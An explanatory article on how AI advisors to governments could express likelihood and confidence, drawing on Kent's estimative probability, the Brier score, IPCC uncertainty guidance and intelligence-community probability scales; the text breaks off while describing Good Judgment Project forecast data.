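# How AI policy advisors should communicate uncertainty to decision makers

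## AI advice to governments and the problem of stating how sure it is

An AI policy advisor is an AI system, usually built on a language model, whose output informs a government decision. It may summarise research for a minister, draft part of an intelligence assessment or forecast the path of a storm. Little of what it produces is certain, so the official who acts on it needs to know how likely each statement is to be true. Human advisors had trouble conveying this long before AI systems did, and the best-known case comes from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1951.

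In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates judged that a Soviet or satellite invasion of Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and an interagency committee had approved it. A few days later, as Board member Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

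The second discovery perhaps shook Kent more than the first. Readers do misunderstand things, but here the writers had signed a sentence in their office's twenty-ninth estimate while agreeing only on its wording. With Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, Kent drew up a chart that tied five grades of likelihood to numbers, from "almost certain" at about 93% down to "almost certainly not" at about 7%. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the numbers were falsely precise, and he gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. But the confusion was real. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. Intelligence services and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have since adopted official scales of the kind Kent wanted.

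### What governments use AI advice for

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans for AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis also said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in the writing. Ellis promised that the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That promise is hard to reconcile with having AI help draft key judgements, because choosing between "likely" and "possible" is a good part of the thinking.

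In Britain the documented uses are closer to library research. Policy Atlas, an experimental tool from the innovation foundation Nesta, searches more than 400 million academic works and 20 million policy documents for evidence on a policy problem, extracts the findings and scores the strength of the evidence. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* reports that roughly 100 people in UK departments had piloted it by September 2026 and that it had supported more than 1,000 searches. According to DSIT, the UK's technology department, ministers' private offices use another tool, Parlex, to analyse parliamentary contributions when they prepare briefings. Avis et al. (2026) tried chatbots, research assistants and systematic-review software on nineteen rapid evidence products, and found them promising in the early stages of research but of limited use on complex questions with many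 parts.

Hurricane forecasting has gone furthest in using AI advice. According to the National Weather Service, the US National Hurricane Center worked with Google DeepMind on a model that it used experimentally in the 2025 season, when its forecasters also began using AI models as guidance for official forecasts. By September 2026, the DeepMind model's track forecasts were more accurate than the Center's official ones for the second season in a row, as Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that the model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts in the days before Hurricane Melissa in 2025. They had some grounds for that trust, because the Center had tested AI tools before using them in operations. *2025 NHC Verification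 Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) describes how the Center also examines the accuracy and bias of its own forecasts, and of the models that feed them, every year.

Policy advice is still a small part of what governments do with AI. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reviewed 200 uses and found relatively few in policy evaluation. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, cites a 2025 union survey of more than 2,000 British civil service managers, in which nearly two in three had used AI. Nine in ten of those users had used it only for basic administration. Governments may not know how much AI text ends up in their policy documents. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

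### Likelihood and confidence

The question "how sure are you?" can refer to likelihood or to confidence. Likelihood is the probability that a stated event or outcome occurs. Confidence is how well founded a judgement is, given the evidence and the agreement behind it, and is not a probability. Anyone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An advisor may also give a 50% chance of success to a policy that nobody has studied, because nothing points either way, but confidence in that estimate is low.

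Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, offer a practical test: high confidence implies that an estimate will change little in response to new information. Suppose an advisor gives a 50% chance that a coin will land heads and a 50% chance that a policy will work in a given town. The coin estimate is based on 1,000 tosses that gave 500 heads, while the policy estimate is based on no trials and treats every success rate as equally plausible. Ten more tosses then give eight heads, and the policy works in eight of the ten towns that try it. A standard rule for updating (add one to the successes and two to the trials, then divide) moves the coin estimate from 50% to 50.3% and the policy estimate from 50% to 75%. An official told only "50%" in each case would not know that it was worth waiting for the towns' results but not for more coin tosses.

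Professionals confuse likelihood with confidence even after defining the terms. In 2007 the US intelligence agencies published an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, and its opening pages defined confidence by the quality of the information behind a judgement. But by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, the agencies used the word 19 times in the key judgements to convey how probable something was, and they never gave both a likelihood and a confidence for the same judgement. For example, they judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by the middle of 2007. A reader could not tell whether they put the chance of a restart nearer 20% or 60%. People could easily make a similar mistake with a tool that scores the strength of evidence, by taking a high score to mean that a policy works when the evidence may well show that it probably fails.

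The coin and the policy also differ in where the doubt comes from. Before the toss, it comes from chance, and more study of a fair coin will not reduce it. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the probability of heads is still 50%, but the doubt now comes only from not having seen the result, and looking would remove it. Statisticians call the first kind aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

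Kent used the example of a newly photographed airfield to make a related distinction between what is knowable and what may not be. Analysts could in principle find out whether the airfield is military, and the aircraft parked on it make that about 90% likely. But it may be impossible for anyone to know whether the owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided. When a matter was important but analysts could not put any odds on it, Kent wanted them to write "possible", without a modifier.

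An AI advisor can have gaps in its knowledge that human experts do not share. If it describes the evidence on a policy as unclear, researchers may disagree, or its search may have missed a study that settles the question. The official should accept the uncertainty in the first case but have someone search again in the second.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The invasion of Yugoslavia never happened, but that one outcome does not show whether 20% or 80% was the better estimate. Judging that takes a run of forecasts. Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a calibrated advisor gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen.

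Friedman and Zeckhauser show that scoring analysts by counting their correct predictions, like a batting average, rewards them for overstating their certainty. An analyst in spring 2012 might have given Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 60% chance of lasting the year in power. If the analyst earns one point for naming the right outcome, the best strategy is to predict flatly that Assad will stay, which earns 0.6 points on average. The same problem arises if the analyst instead earns the probability he or she placed on the outcome that occurs. Reporting 60% then earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while claiming 100% still earns 0.6.

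The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes away the reward for bluffing. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An advisor's score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. For an analyst who believes the probability is *p* and states *q*, the expected score is

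*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what the analyst states. The term before it is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as *q* moves away from *p*, so honesty gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. On the Syrian question, the expected score is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

Two hypothetical advisors forecast the same ten events. Advisor A gives five of them an 80% probability and the other five 60%, while Advisor B gives all ten 95%.

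| Events | What happened | A's squared errors | B's squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4 occurred, 1 did not | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 | 4 × 0.0025 + 1 × 0.9025 = 0.91 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 occurred, 2 did not | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 | 3 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025 = 1.81 |
| Brier score (average of ten) | 7 occurred, 3 did not | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Both advisors thought every event more likely than not, so each was right seven times out of ten, but B scores worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. Ten forecasts are enough to cast doubt on B's probabilities, because if the events were independent and each had a 95% chance, three or more misses would occur only about 1% of the time. The same number is too small to show that A is well calibrated. Five events that each have an 80% chance produce exactly four hits only 41% of the time, so A's perfect match was partly luck.

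A well-calibrated advisor can also be unhelpful. An advisor who gave 70% to all ten events would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.21, almost as well as A, but would not help the official tell the more likely events from the less likely ones. The score changes very little when an advisor leaves out a rare disaster. An advisor who believes that a catastrophe has a 2% chance but reports 0% adds only 0.0004 to the expected score, though the 2% may be the number the government most needed. Friedman and Zeckhauser call the underlying mistake consequence neglect, which means focusing on how probable each scenario is and neglecting how much harm it would do.

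Scoring also requires known outcomes. Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether a storm made landfall, but many policy judgements take years to resolve or concern an option the government then rejects. Even when the outcomes are known, a ministry can score an AI system only if it has recorded which passages came from that system.

### Where meaning can be lost

A judgement passes through several stages before anyone acts on it, and it can go wrong at each. Advisors forming the judgement are under pressure to claim more than the evidence supports. Kent's estimators could not simply write that something was impossible to estimate, because their customers would threaten to ask people who knew less.

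An advisor with a clear probability in mind can still convey the wrong one by putting it into words. Kent noticed that an analyst who sees a 30% chance of something important and calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than intended. Stating the number avoids that, but few analysts did. Among 379 declassified US estimates from 1964 to 1994, Friedman and Zeckhauser found only 16 that expressed probability in numbers of any kind, even counting phrases such as "close to even".

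Readers of an estimate expressed in words supply their own odds, as the Policy Planning Staff did with "serious possibility". If an AI system summarizes the document for a minister, it also reads and rewrites those words before the minister sees them.

Combining several sources into one statement can also lose meaning, which is easy to miss because agreement looks like strong evidence. The phrase the Board agreed on covered estimates from 20% to 80%. Several AI models may actually give the same answer, but this is still weak evidence if they share the same errors.

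## The IPCC's scales for confidence and likelihood

Kent gave up printing his chart in every estimate, but climate scientists have used something like it since 2000. The IPCC is the United Nations body in which scientists assess research on climate change for 195 governments. These scientists mostly review other people's work. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops, puts the last full assessment at about 60,000 references and each of its three main reports at 2,000 to 3,000 pages. The scientists have to tell governments how sure the main findings are. An AI policy advisor that summarises a literature for a minister has much the same job.

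IPCC reports have used graded language for uncertainty since 1990, but authors had no common guidance until Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote some for the Third Assessment. The three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and ways of cutting emissions, then applied it in different ways. They still differed in the Fourth Assessment of 2007, after a revision of the guidance in 2005. The group on emissions used only ratings of evidence and agreement, while the other two interpreted the confidence and likelihood scales differently. In July 2010, scientists from all three groups met in California to work out a common approach. By November, a writing team had finished the guidance that authors still use, which also addressed recommendations from an outside review of the IPCC that year. Both scales had included numbers in 2007, and the team removed them from the confidence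 scale.

Even the earlier scales made the IPCC's finding on the causes of warming easier to interpret. In 1996 the IPCC reported that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2007 it reported that rising greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and readers could look up "very likely" to see that it meant a probability of more than 90%.

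### From evidence to confidence

Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (theory, data, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work agree.

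Authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement means how far the scientific community accepts an explanation, not whether the chapter team agrees. It also differs from consistency, since ten weak studies can give the same answer without convincing other scientists.

The two ratings determine what authors do next. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of those holds, they give a level of confidence or a probability when they can, and otherwise report only the ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings.

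Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. None of them stands for a percentage. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams that both see medium evidence and high agreement can choose different levels. Authors should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they present them.

Authors assign a likelihood last, and only if they have a basis for a probability, such as statistical analysis, model runs or a formal survey of experts. They normally do so only if their confidence is already high or very high, and in that case they need not state it. "Likely" on its own in an IPCC report therefore implies high confidence. A person or AI system that shortens "likely (medium confidence)" to "likely" overstates the confidence in the finding to readers who know this rule.

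When the evidence is overwhelming, the IPCC may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, as it did in 2007 when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

### The likelihood table

Mastrandrea and colleagues tie seven terms to ranges of probability.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
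| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The ranges overlap because most of the terms set only a minimum or a maximum probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, so it also covers an outcome with a 95% chance. This suits authors who can defend a lower bound but not an upper one. Suppose studies indicate that the chance of a drought is well above two-thirds, but a known weakness in the models keeps the team from judging how far above. The team can accurately call the drought "likely", but couldn't justify the upper limit in a range of 66% to 90%. The ranges also have deliberately fuzzy edges, so there is little point in arguing over whether 65% qualifies.

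The drawback is that "likely" on its own does not distinguish 67% from 99%. A careful reader might guess that the authors would have written "very likely" if they could have defended it, but can't be sure. The problem is worse with "unlikely", which covers everything from zero to a one-in-three chance. A government deciding whether to move a hospital off a flood plain would treat those very differently. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer them to give a range such as 90–95%, or the whole distribution, instead of using the terms. Lay readers often attach quite different numbers to the terms anyway, as a later section describes.

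Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase is for cases like the fair coin, where there are grounds for a probability near one half. For the policy that nobody has studied, the right description is "limited evidence, low agreement".

### Matching precision to knowledge

Authors use six criteria, A to F, to decide how precise to be about a quantity, based on what they know. The last column gives examples from an invented programme of grants for loft insulation.

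| | What the authors know | What they give | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known | Ratings of evidence and agreement only, with the main factors explained | Effect on neighbourhood spirit |
| B | The direction but not the size | Confidence if possible, and why they do not expect the opposite | Gas use falls |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, with the assumptions | Each home saves hundreds of kilowatt-hours a year, not tens or thousands |
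| D | A range | Likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | Gas use falls by 1% to 11% |
| E | The probability of an event or outcome | Likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high | There is a 75% chance that the saving exceeds 4% |
| F | A full probability distribution | A graph or percentiles, including the extremes, with the same condition on confidence | The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 1%, 6% and 11% |

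The 2005 guidance treated its version of this list as a hierarchy, but the 2010 guidance does not. Some fields will never produce an F finding, and a well-supported B finding can matter more to a government than a probability distribution for something trivial. With a language model, the criteria are most useful for preventing unsupported precision. The model can produce "73%" as easily as "gas use falls", so someone has to check that the evidence meets criterion E before a percentage goes into the brief.

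### The traceable account

Every key finding needs a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the finding and how the authors weighed them. The account may cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled conflicting research, and what they assumed.

The Fourth Assessment's warming projections illustrate such an account. For each emissions scenario, the report gave a likely range from 40% below to 60% above the average of the main climate models. This range was a judgement, because there was no formal method for combining the results of several kinds of model, each with its own statistics. It extended further above the average than below because simulations that included the carbon cycle pointed to extra warming. A scientist who thinks the upper end is too high can see which step to dispute. An AI system can write a plausible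 rationale for almost any grade afterwards, so its account is more credible if it records each rating before moving on to the next.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn author teams that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that they anchor on figures from earlier versions. One remedy is for each author to write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion. If Kent's colleagues had done this in 1951, they would have seen that their estimates ranged from 20% to 80% before anyone approved the phrase. The precaution makes just as much sense for AI models that can read one another's answers or last year's brief.

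AI policy advisors can easily adopt two more pieces of the IPCC's advice. Experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete theory or model, so advisors should look for it deliberately. Because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, advisors should consider giving both figures.

### Disputes over the scales

IPCC authors have not applied these rules consistently. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood analysed the wording of three special reports that followed the Fifth Assessment, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice, and interviewed IPCC authors. The use of confidence terms had already grown considerably in earlier reports, and it kept growing in these three. Authors were still unsure how the scales for evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood fitted together.

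More use of confidence terms need not mean more misuse, because much research on land or adaptation yields no probabilities, and the rules prescribe the confidence scale for such findings. The confusion among authors is harder to excuse, though Janzwood recommends clarifying the framework rather than scrapping it.

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) measured that confusion. In 2018 they surveyed scientists working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports, and roughly 200 answered the questions on probability. Respondents saw "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence, and gave the range of probabilities they thought each pairing meant. For "likely", half of the ranges fell inside the official one when the term was paired with high confidence, but only 18% did when it was paired with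 medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the shares were 42% with high confidence and 20% with medium.

The scoring was strict enough to count 60–90% as a wrong answer for "likely", although the official boundaries are fuzzy, so the low shares of correct answers somewhat exaggerate the confusion. But the same scoring applied at both levels of confidence, and the share still dropped sharply between them. Authors who saw "medium confidence" moved their numbers towards 50%, so they let confidence change the likelihood. Only 12% followed the instruction not to assign a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low.

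Use of the guidance also differed by discipline. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers, though only 16 physical scientists answered. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" The scales plainly fit some social science badly, and most policy advice draws on social science.

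These results support printing the numbers beside the words, as Kause and colleagues recommend, more than they support dropping the words. Even specialists can misstate the ranges. Kause and colleagues' own paper gives "very likely" as 66–100% in one place and "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10% in another. An AI advisor could insert the official range automatically each time it used a term.

A deeper objection is that the numbers behind "likely" may not be probabilities that a finding is true. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traced several uses of the word back to the underlying studies. In 2013, for example, the IPCC reported that greenhouse gases had likely warmed the surface by 0.5 to 1.3°C between 1951 and 2010, a range it took from classical confidence intervals. A 90% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 90%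 of repeated uses, which doesn't mean there is a 90% probability that this one interval contains it.

The same report gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely global warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That range came from Bayesian studies, which start from a prior view of the answer, update it with data and do give a probability that the range is right. The Sixth Assessment combined Bayesian and classical studies. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave 0.89 to 1.17°C, a classical one 0.92 to 1.30°C and a third study 0.94 to 1.22°C. The assessment's likely range was 0.8 to 1.3°C, the smallest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three.

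The IPCC also adjusts the terms by judgement. The studies behind the 2013 figure for greenhouse gases implied "very likely", but the IPCC lowered it to "likely" because the studies did not capture every source of error. This is legitimate because the ranges overlap, and "likely" (66–100%) still includes the original 90%.

Dethier defends the practice with a "thin" reading, on which an IPCC likelihood is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence fits a claim, by the best method available. This reading lets authors summarise a field whose members use different statistics. The drawback is that nobody should use the score directly to calculate expected losses, which an official may want to do. Dethier replies that a purely Bayesian figure would not give the true odds either, because the climate models behind it are idealised. His argument is a good reason to keep the terms in a review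 of thousands of studies, but a weaker one for an AI advisor that answers one question for one decision, because the advisor can state which kind of number it is giving.

Politics is another source of distrust. Governments approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line, almost always by consensus, so a delegation that dislikes a sentence can bargain over it. In the current cycle, there has been friction over the report outlines. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*, some delegations pushed for edits that weakened or removed scientific language the IPCC had previously accepted. In Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action*, an IPCC vice-chair voiced concern that the outlines lacked some fundamental scientific terms. Neither account shows a government changing "very likely" to "likely".

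Fixed terms would at least make such a change easy to spot, because each term has a number and the underlying chapter contains the authors' reasoning. Governments accept the chapters as a whole and do not negotiate their text. This check is imperfect because authors may revise a chapter slightly to match the approved summary, a step known as "trickle-back". Still, line-by-line approval of the summary gives governments a stake in findings they might otherwise ignore. A ministry that edits an AI advisor's drafts could keep a similar check by storing the system's original grades.

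### The Seventh Assessment and the UN's AI panel

None of these criticisms has yet changed the guidance. The IPCC did not revise it for the Sixth Assessment, and a February 2026 briefing by Skea and colleagues still cited the 2010 version as the basis for confidence statements. The briefing has no official standing, though Skea chairs the IPCC. The IPCC (2026) said that recommendations from workshops held that month would guide Seventh Assessment authors, and one aim of the workshops was to see how systematic reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. No decision to revise the guidance appears to have followed. Little time remains for a revision, because expert review of the first draft on physical science was due to run from 10 August to 2 October, according to an IPCC (2026) notice to reviewers.

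The proposals under discussion would add to the scales. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2010 guidance, object that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. They want IPCC authors to base confidence on systematic reviews, which find and select studies by stated rules. Skea and colleagues suggest borrowing from GRADE, a framework for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. Its users consider the risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (studies of a somewhat different question), imprecision and publication bias. These criteria are more specific than "type, amount, quality, and consistency", although none directly covers whether the studies are independent of one another.

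On 1 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) published the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty scientists and experts that, like the IPCC, assesses evidence for governments without prescribing policy. The report's executive summary gives no confidence levels or defined likelihoods for its findings, and the table of contents lists no key to probability words (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel writes, for example, that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A minister cannot tell whether "may" means a 2% or a 40% chance, or how much evidence supports the claim.

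The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has an excuse for not giving confidence levels, since the field moves fast and its report is preliminary, with the first comprehensive one due in 2027. Many of its findings would probably fall under criterion A, where IPCC authors don't give a confidence level either. But IPCC authors would still report how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed. The panel warns that users often take a language model's confident wording as a sign of reliability, yet readers of the panel's own summary have little besides its wording to judge how reliable the findings are.

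### Grading one claim

Skea and colleagues say that AI cannot assign confidence and likelihood. They argue that the grades need human judgement, including knowledge that experts have not yet published, and they cite research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident. They also argue that gradual improvement will not remove such limits. That claim goes further than their evidence, because people can measure overconfidence and correct for it. Elsewhere, the briefing lists "confidence calibration" among the possible uses of small language models. Policy Atlas, the British research tool, already scores the strength of evidence, so it helps to identify where grading requires judgement.

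Suppose a minister asks whether the loft insulation grants would cut gas use. The advisor finds ten documents. Seven are papers about meter readings from a single pilot scheme, one is a randomised trial from a much warmer country, one is an engineering model, and one is a think tank's summary of the pilot.

The advisor should first separate the parts of the claim, because under the IPCC's rules authors grade a cause and its effect separately. The national saving depends on how many households take the grant, so the finding to grade here is that homes that take the grant use less gas.

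To rate the evidence, the advisor must first judge which sources are independent. The seven papers and the think tank's summary all rely on one set of readings, so they form one line of evidence. The trial is another. The model is a third only if its engineers did not tune it to the pilot's data, which the advisor may have to find out from an appendix or by having someone ask them. Having seven papers still helps, since different methods guard against mistakes in the analysis, but they cannot correct for faulty meters or untypical homes. Two or three lines of mixed quality make "medium evidence", though an advisor that counted all ten documents separately would probably have called it "robust".

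Advisors need to assess agreement with the same care. If one research group wrote all seven papers, they count as one opinion, and the advisor has to look for views outside that group. Suppose the advisor finds that researchers accept that insulation slows heat loss, but dispute how much of the saving is lost when residents keep their homes warmer. Agreement is then high on the direction of the effect and medium on its size. Getting the same answer from five runs of the same language model does not increase agreement in this sense, for reasons a later section explains.

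The direction falls under criterion B. Medium evidence, high agreement and well-understood physics make "high confidence" defensible, though another assessor could reasonably choose "medium".

A mistake about independence does the most damage when the advisor judges the size of the saving. Suppose the grants pay for themselves if they save more than 4%, and each of the seven papers estimates a saving of 6% with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 3 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the advisor starts with no view about the saving, one such estimate gives a 75% chance that it exceeds 4%, which is "likely" on the IPCC's scale. If the advisor wrongly treats the papers as seven independent studies, when they all use the same meter readings, the standard error shrinks to 3/√7, or about 1.1 points, and the chance appears to rise to 96%, which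 is "very likely".

Even the 75% covers only sampling error in the pilot, and homes elsewhere may differ. Confidence in it is therefore medium at best. Criterion E calls for high confidence, so a strict advisor would leave out the likelihood. But the IPCC sometimes publishes a likelihood and states the lower confidence alongside it. In 2013, for example, it called warming of more than 6°C from doubled carbon dioxide very unlikely, with medium confidence.

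The minister may also want to know whether the savings will last ten years. If no study followed the homes for more than two years and researchers disagree about what happens later, "about as likely as not" would be wrong. The brief could then read:

> Homes that take the grant use less gas (high confidence). The saving is likely (66–100%) to exceed 4% in the first year (medium confidence). There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether the saving lasts ten years.

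The traceable account should state that seven of the ten sources analyse the same meter readings and an eighth repeats their results, because readers can't tell this from the grades.

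## Probability scales in intelligence services and what rounding to words costs

The insulation brief's second sentence uses "likely (66–100%)" and "medium confidence". This follows IPCC practice but would break two rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for American intelligence agencies. *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), defines "likely" as 55–80% and bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

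### Three meanings of "likely"

ICD 203 divides probability into seven bands and gives two sets of names for them, so 55–80% can be called "likely" or "probable". Analysts who use both sets in one document must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. The bands do not overlap, unlike the IPCC's ranges, so an American analyst's "likely" excludes a 90% chance.

British Defence Intelligence developed a similar scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and all the UK's intelligence assessors now use an updated form. The current version, the Probability Yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), also has seven ranges but leaves gaps between them. For example, "unlikely" stops at about 35% and "realistic possibility" starts at about 40%. The gaps presumably keep analysts from arguing over a percentage point or two. But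 one gap runs from 50% to about 55%, so the yardstick has no term for a probability of exactly 50%.

| Term | IPCC | US (ICD 203) | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (UK: "highly likely") | 90–100% | 80–95% | about 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | about 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | about 25–35% |
| Very unlikely (UK: "highly unlikely") | 0–10% | 5–20% | about 10–20% |

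An American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not".

Suppose an AI advisor tells two departments that a flood is likely. Temporary barriers would cost £7 million and prevent £10 million of damage, so they are worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 70%. An environment department that takes the middle of the IPCC's range for "likely" would assume an 83% chance and buy the barriers, while a defence department that takes the middle of the yardstick's range would assume 65% and not buy them.

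An AI advisor can also mix these lexicons (official lists of probability words and their ranges) within one brief. If it copies "likely" from both an IPCC chapter on drought and an intelligence assessment of unrest, the word will have two meanings in the brief, with nothing to alert the reader. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell analysts to use the yardstick and to explain any other probability language. The IPCC's "likely" has no single equivalent on the yardstick, because 66–100% covers part of "likely" and all of "highly likely" and "almost certain", so the advisor has to print the original range.

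### Confidence without a definition

The American ban on combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence followed years of problems with how intelligence agencies expressed confidence. The agencies rarely stated explicit confidence levels before the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which included them without explanation. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. The first version of ICD 203, issued in 2007, told analysts to state their level of confidence and explain its basis, but did not define the levels.

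According to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, most agencies settled on high, moderate and low confidence but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore agree about the evidence and still report different confidence levels.

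Senior readers complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to separate the two kinds of statement in the President's Daily Brief. The 2015 version of ICD 203 made this a general rule, but the confusion continued, and agencies were still writing new guidance in December 2018.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The assessment included a guide to fourteen probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought this was less likely or trusted the evidence less.

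Putting probability and confidence in separate sentences can't fully solve the problem, because the two scales are not independent. The 2019 paper from ODNI calls it plausible to say with moderate confidence that one imaginary country, Sylvania, will "probably" invade another, Freedonia, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. The updating rule from the coin example shows why. With no trials the rule gives 50%, and reaching 95% takes 18 successes in 18 trials. An extreme estimate therefore needs support that an estimate near 50% does not. That support can come from outside the case itself, since a century of peace between two countries is a good reason to give war tomorrow almost no chance.

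Under the UK government's published framework, assessors rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. That statement is probably more useful to an official than the rating. American analysts appeared to default to "moderate" for most products, and a language model could do the same.

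A scheme that the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried in 1976 may suit AI advisors better. It gave the probability of a judgement as a percentage and confidence in the agency's sources as a letter. The agency dropped the scheme, but readers are unlikely to mistake a letter for a probability.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he thought the odds were favourable. Under ICD 203, they would have had to write "unlikely", which is much better. But "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%, so Kennedy would still have known less than his advisors, if their estimate was precise enough to distinguish 30% from 40%.

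Friedman and colleagues tested whether such differences mean anything. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The data covered 1,832 people who each made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year, and 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. Forecasters entered their probabilities as numbers.

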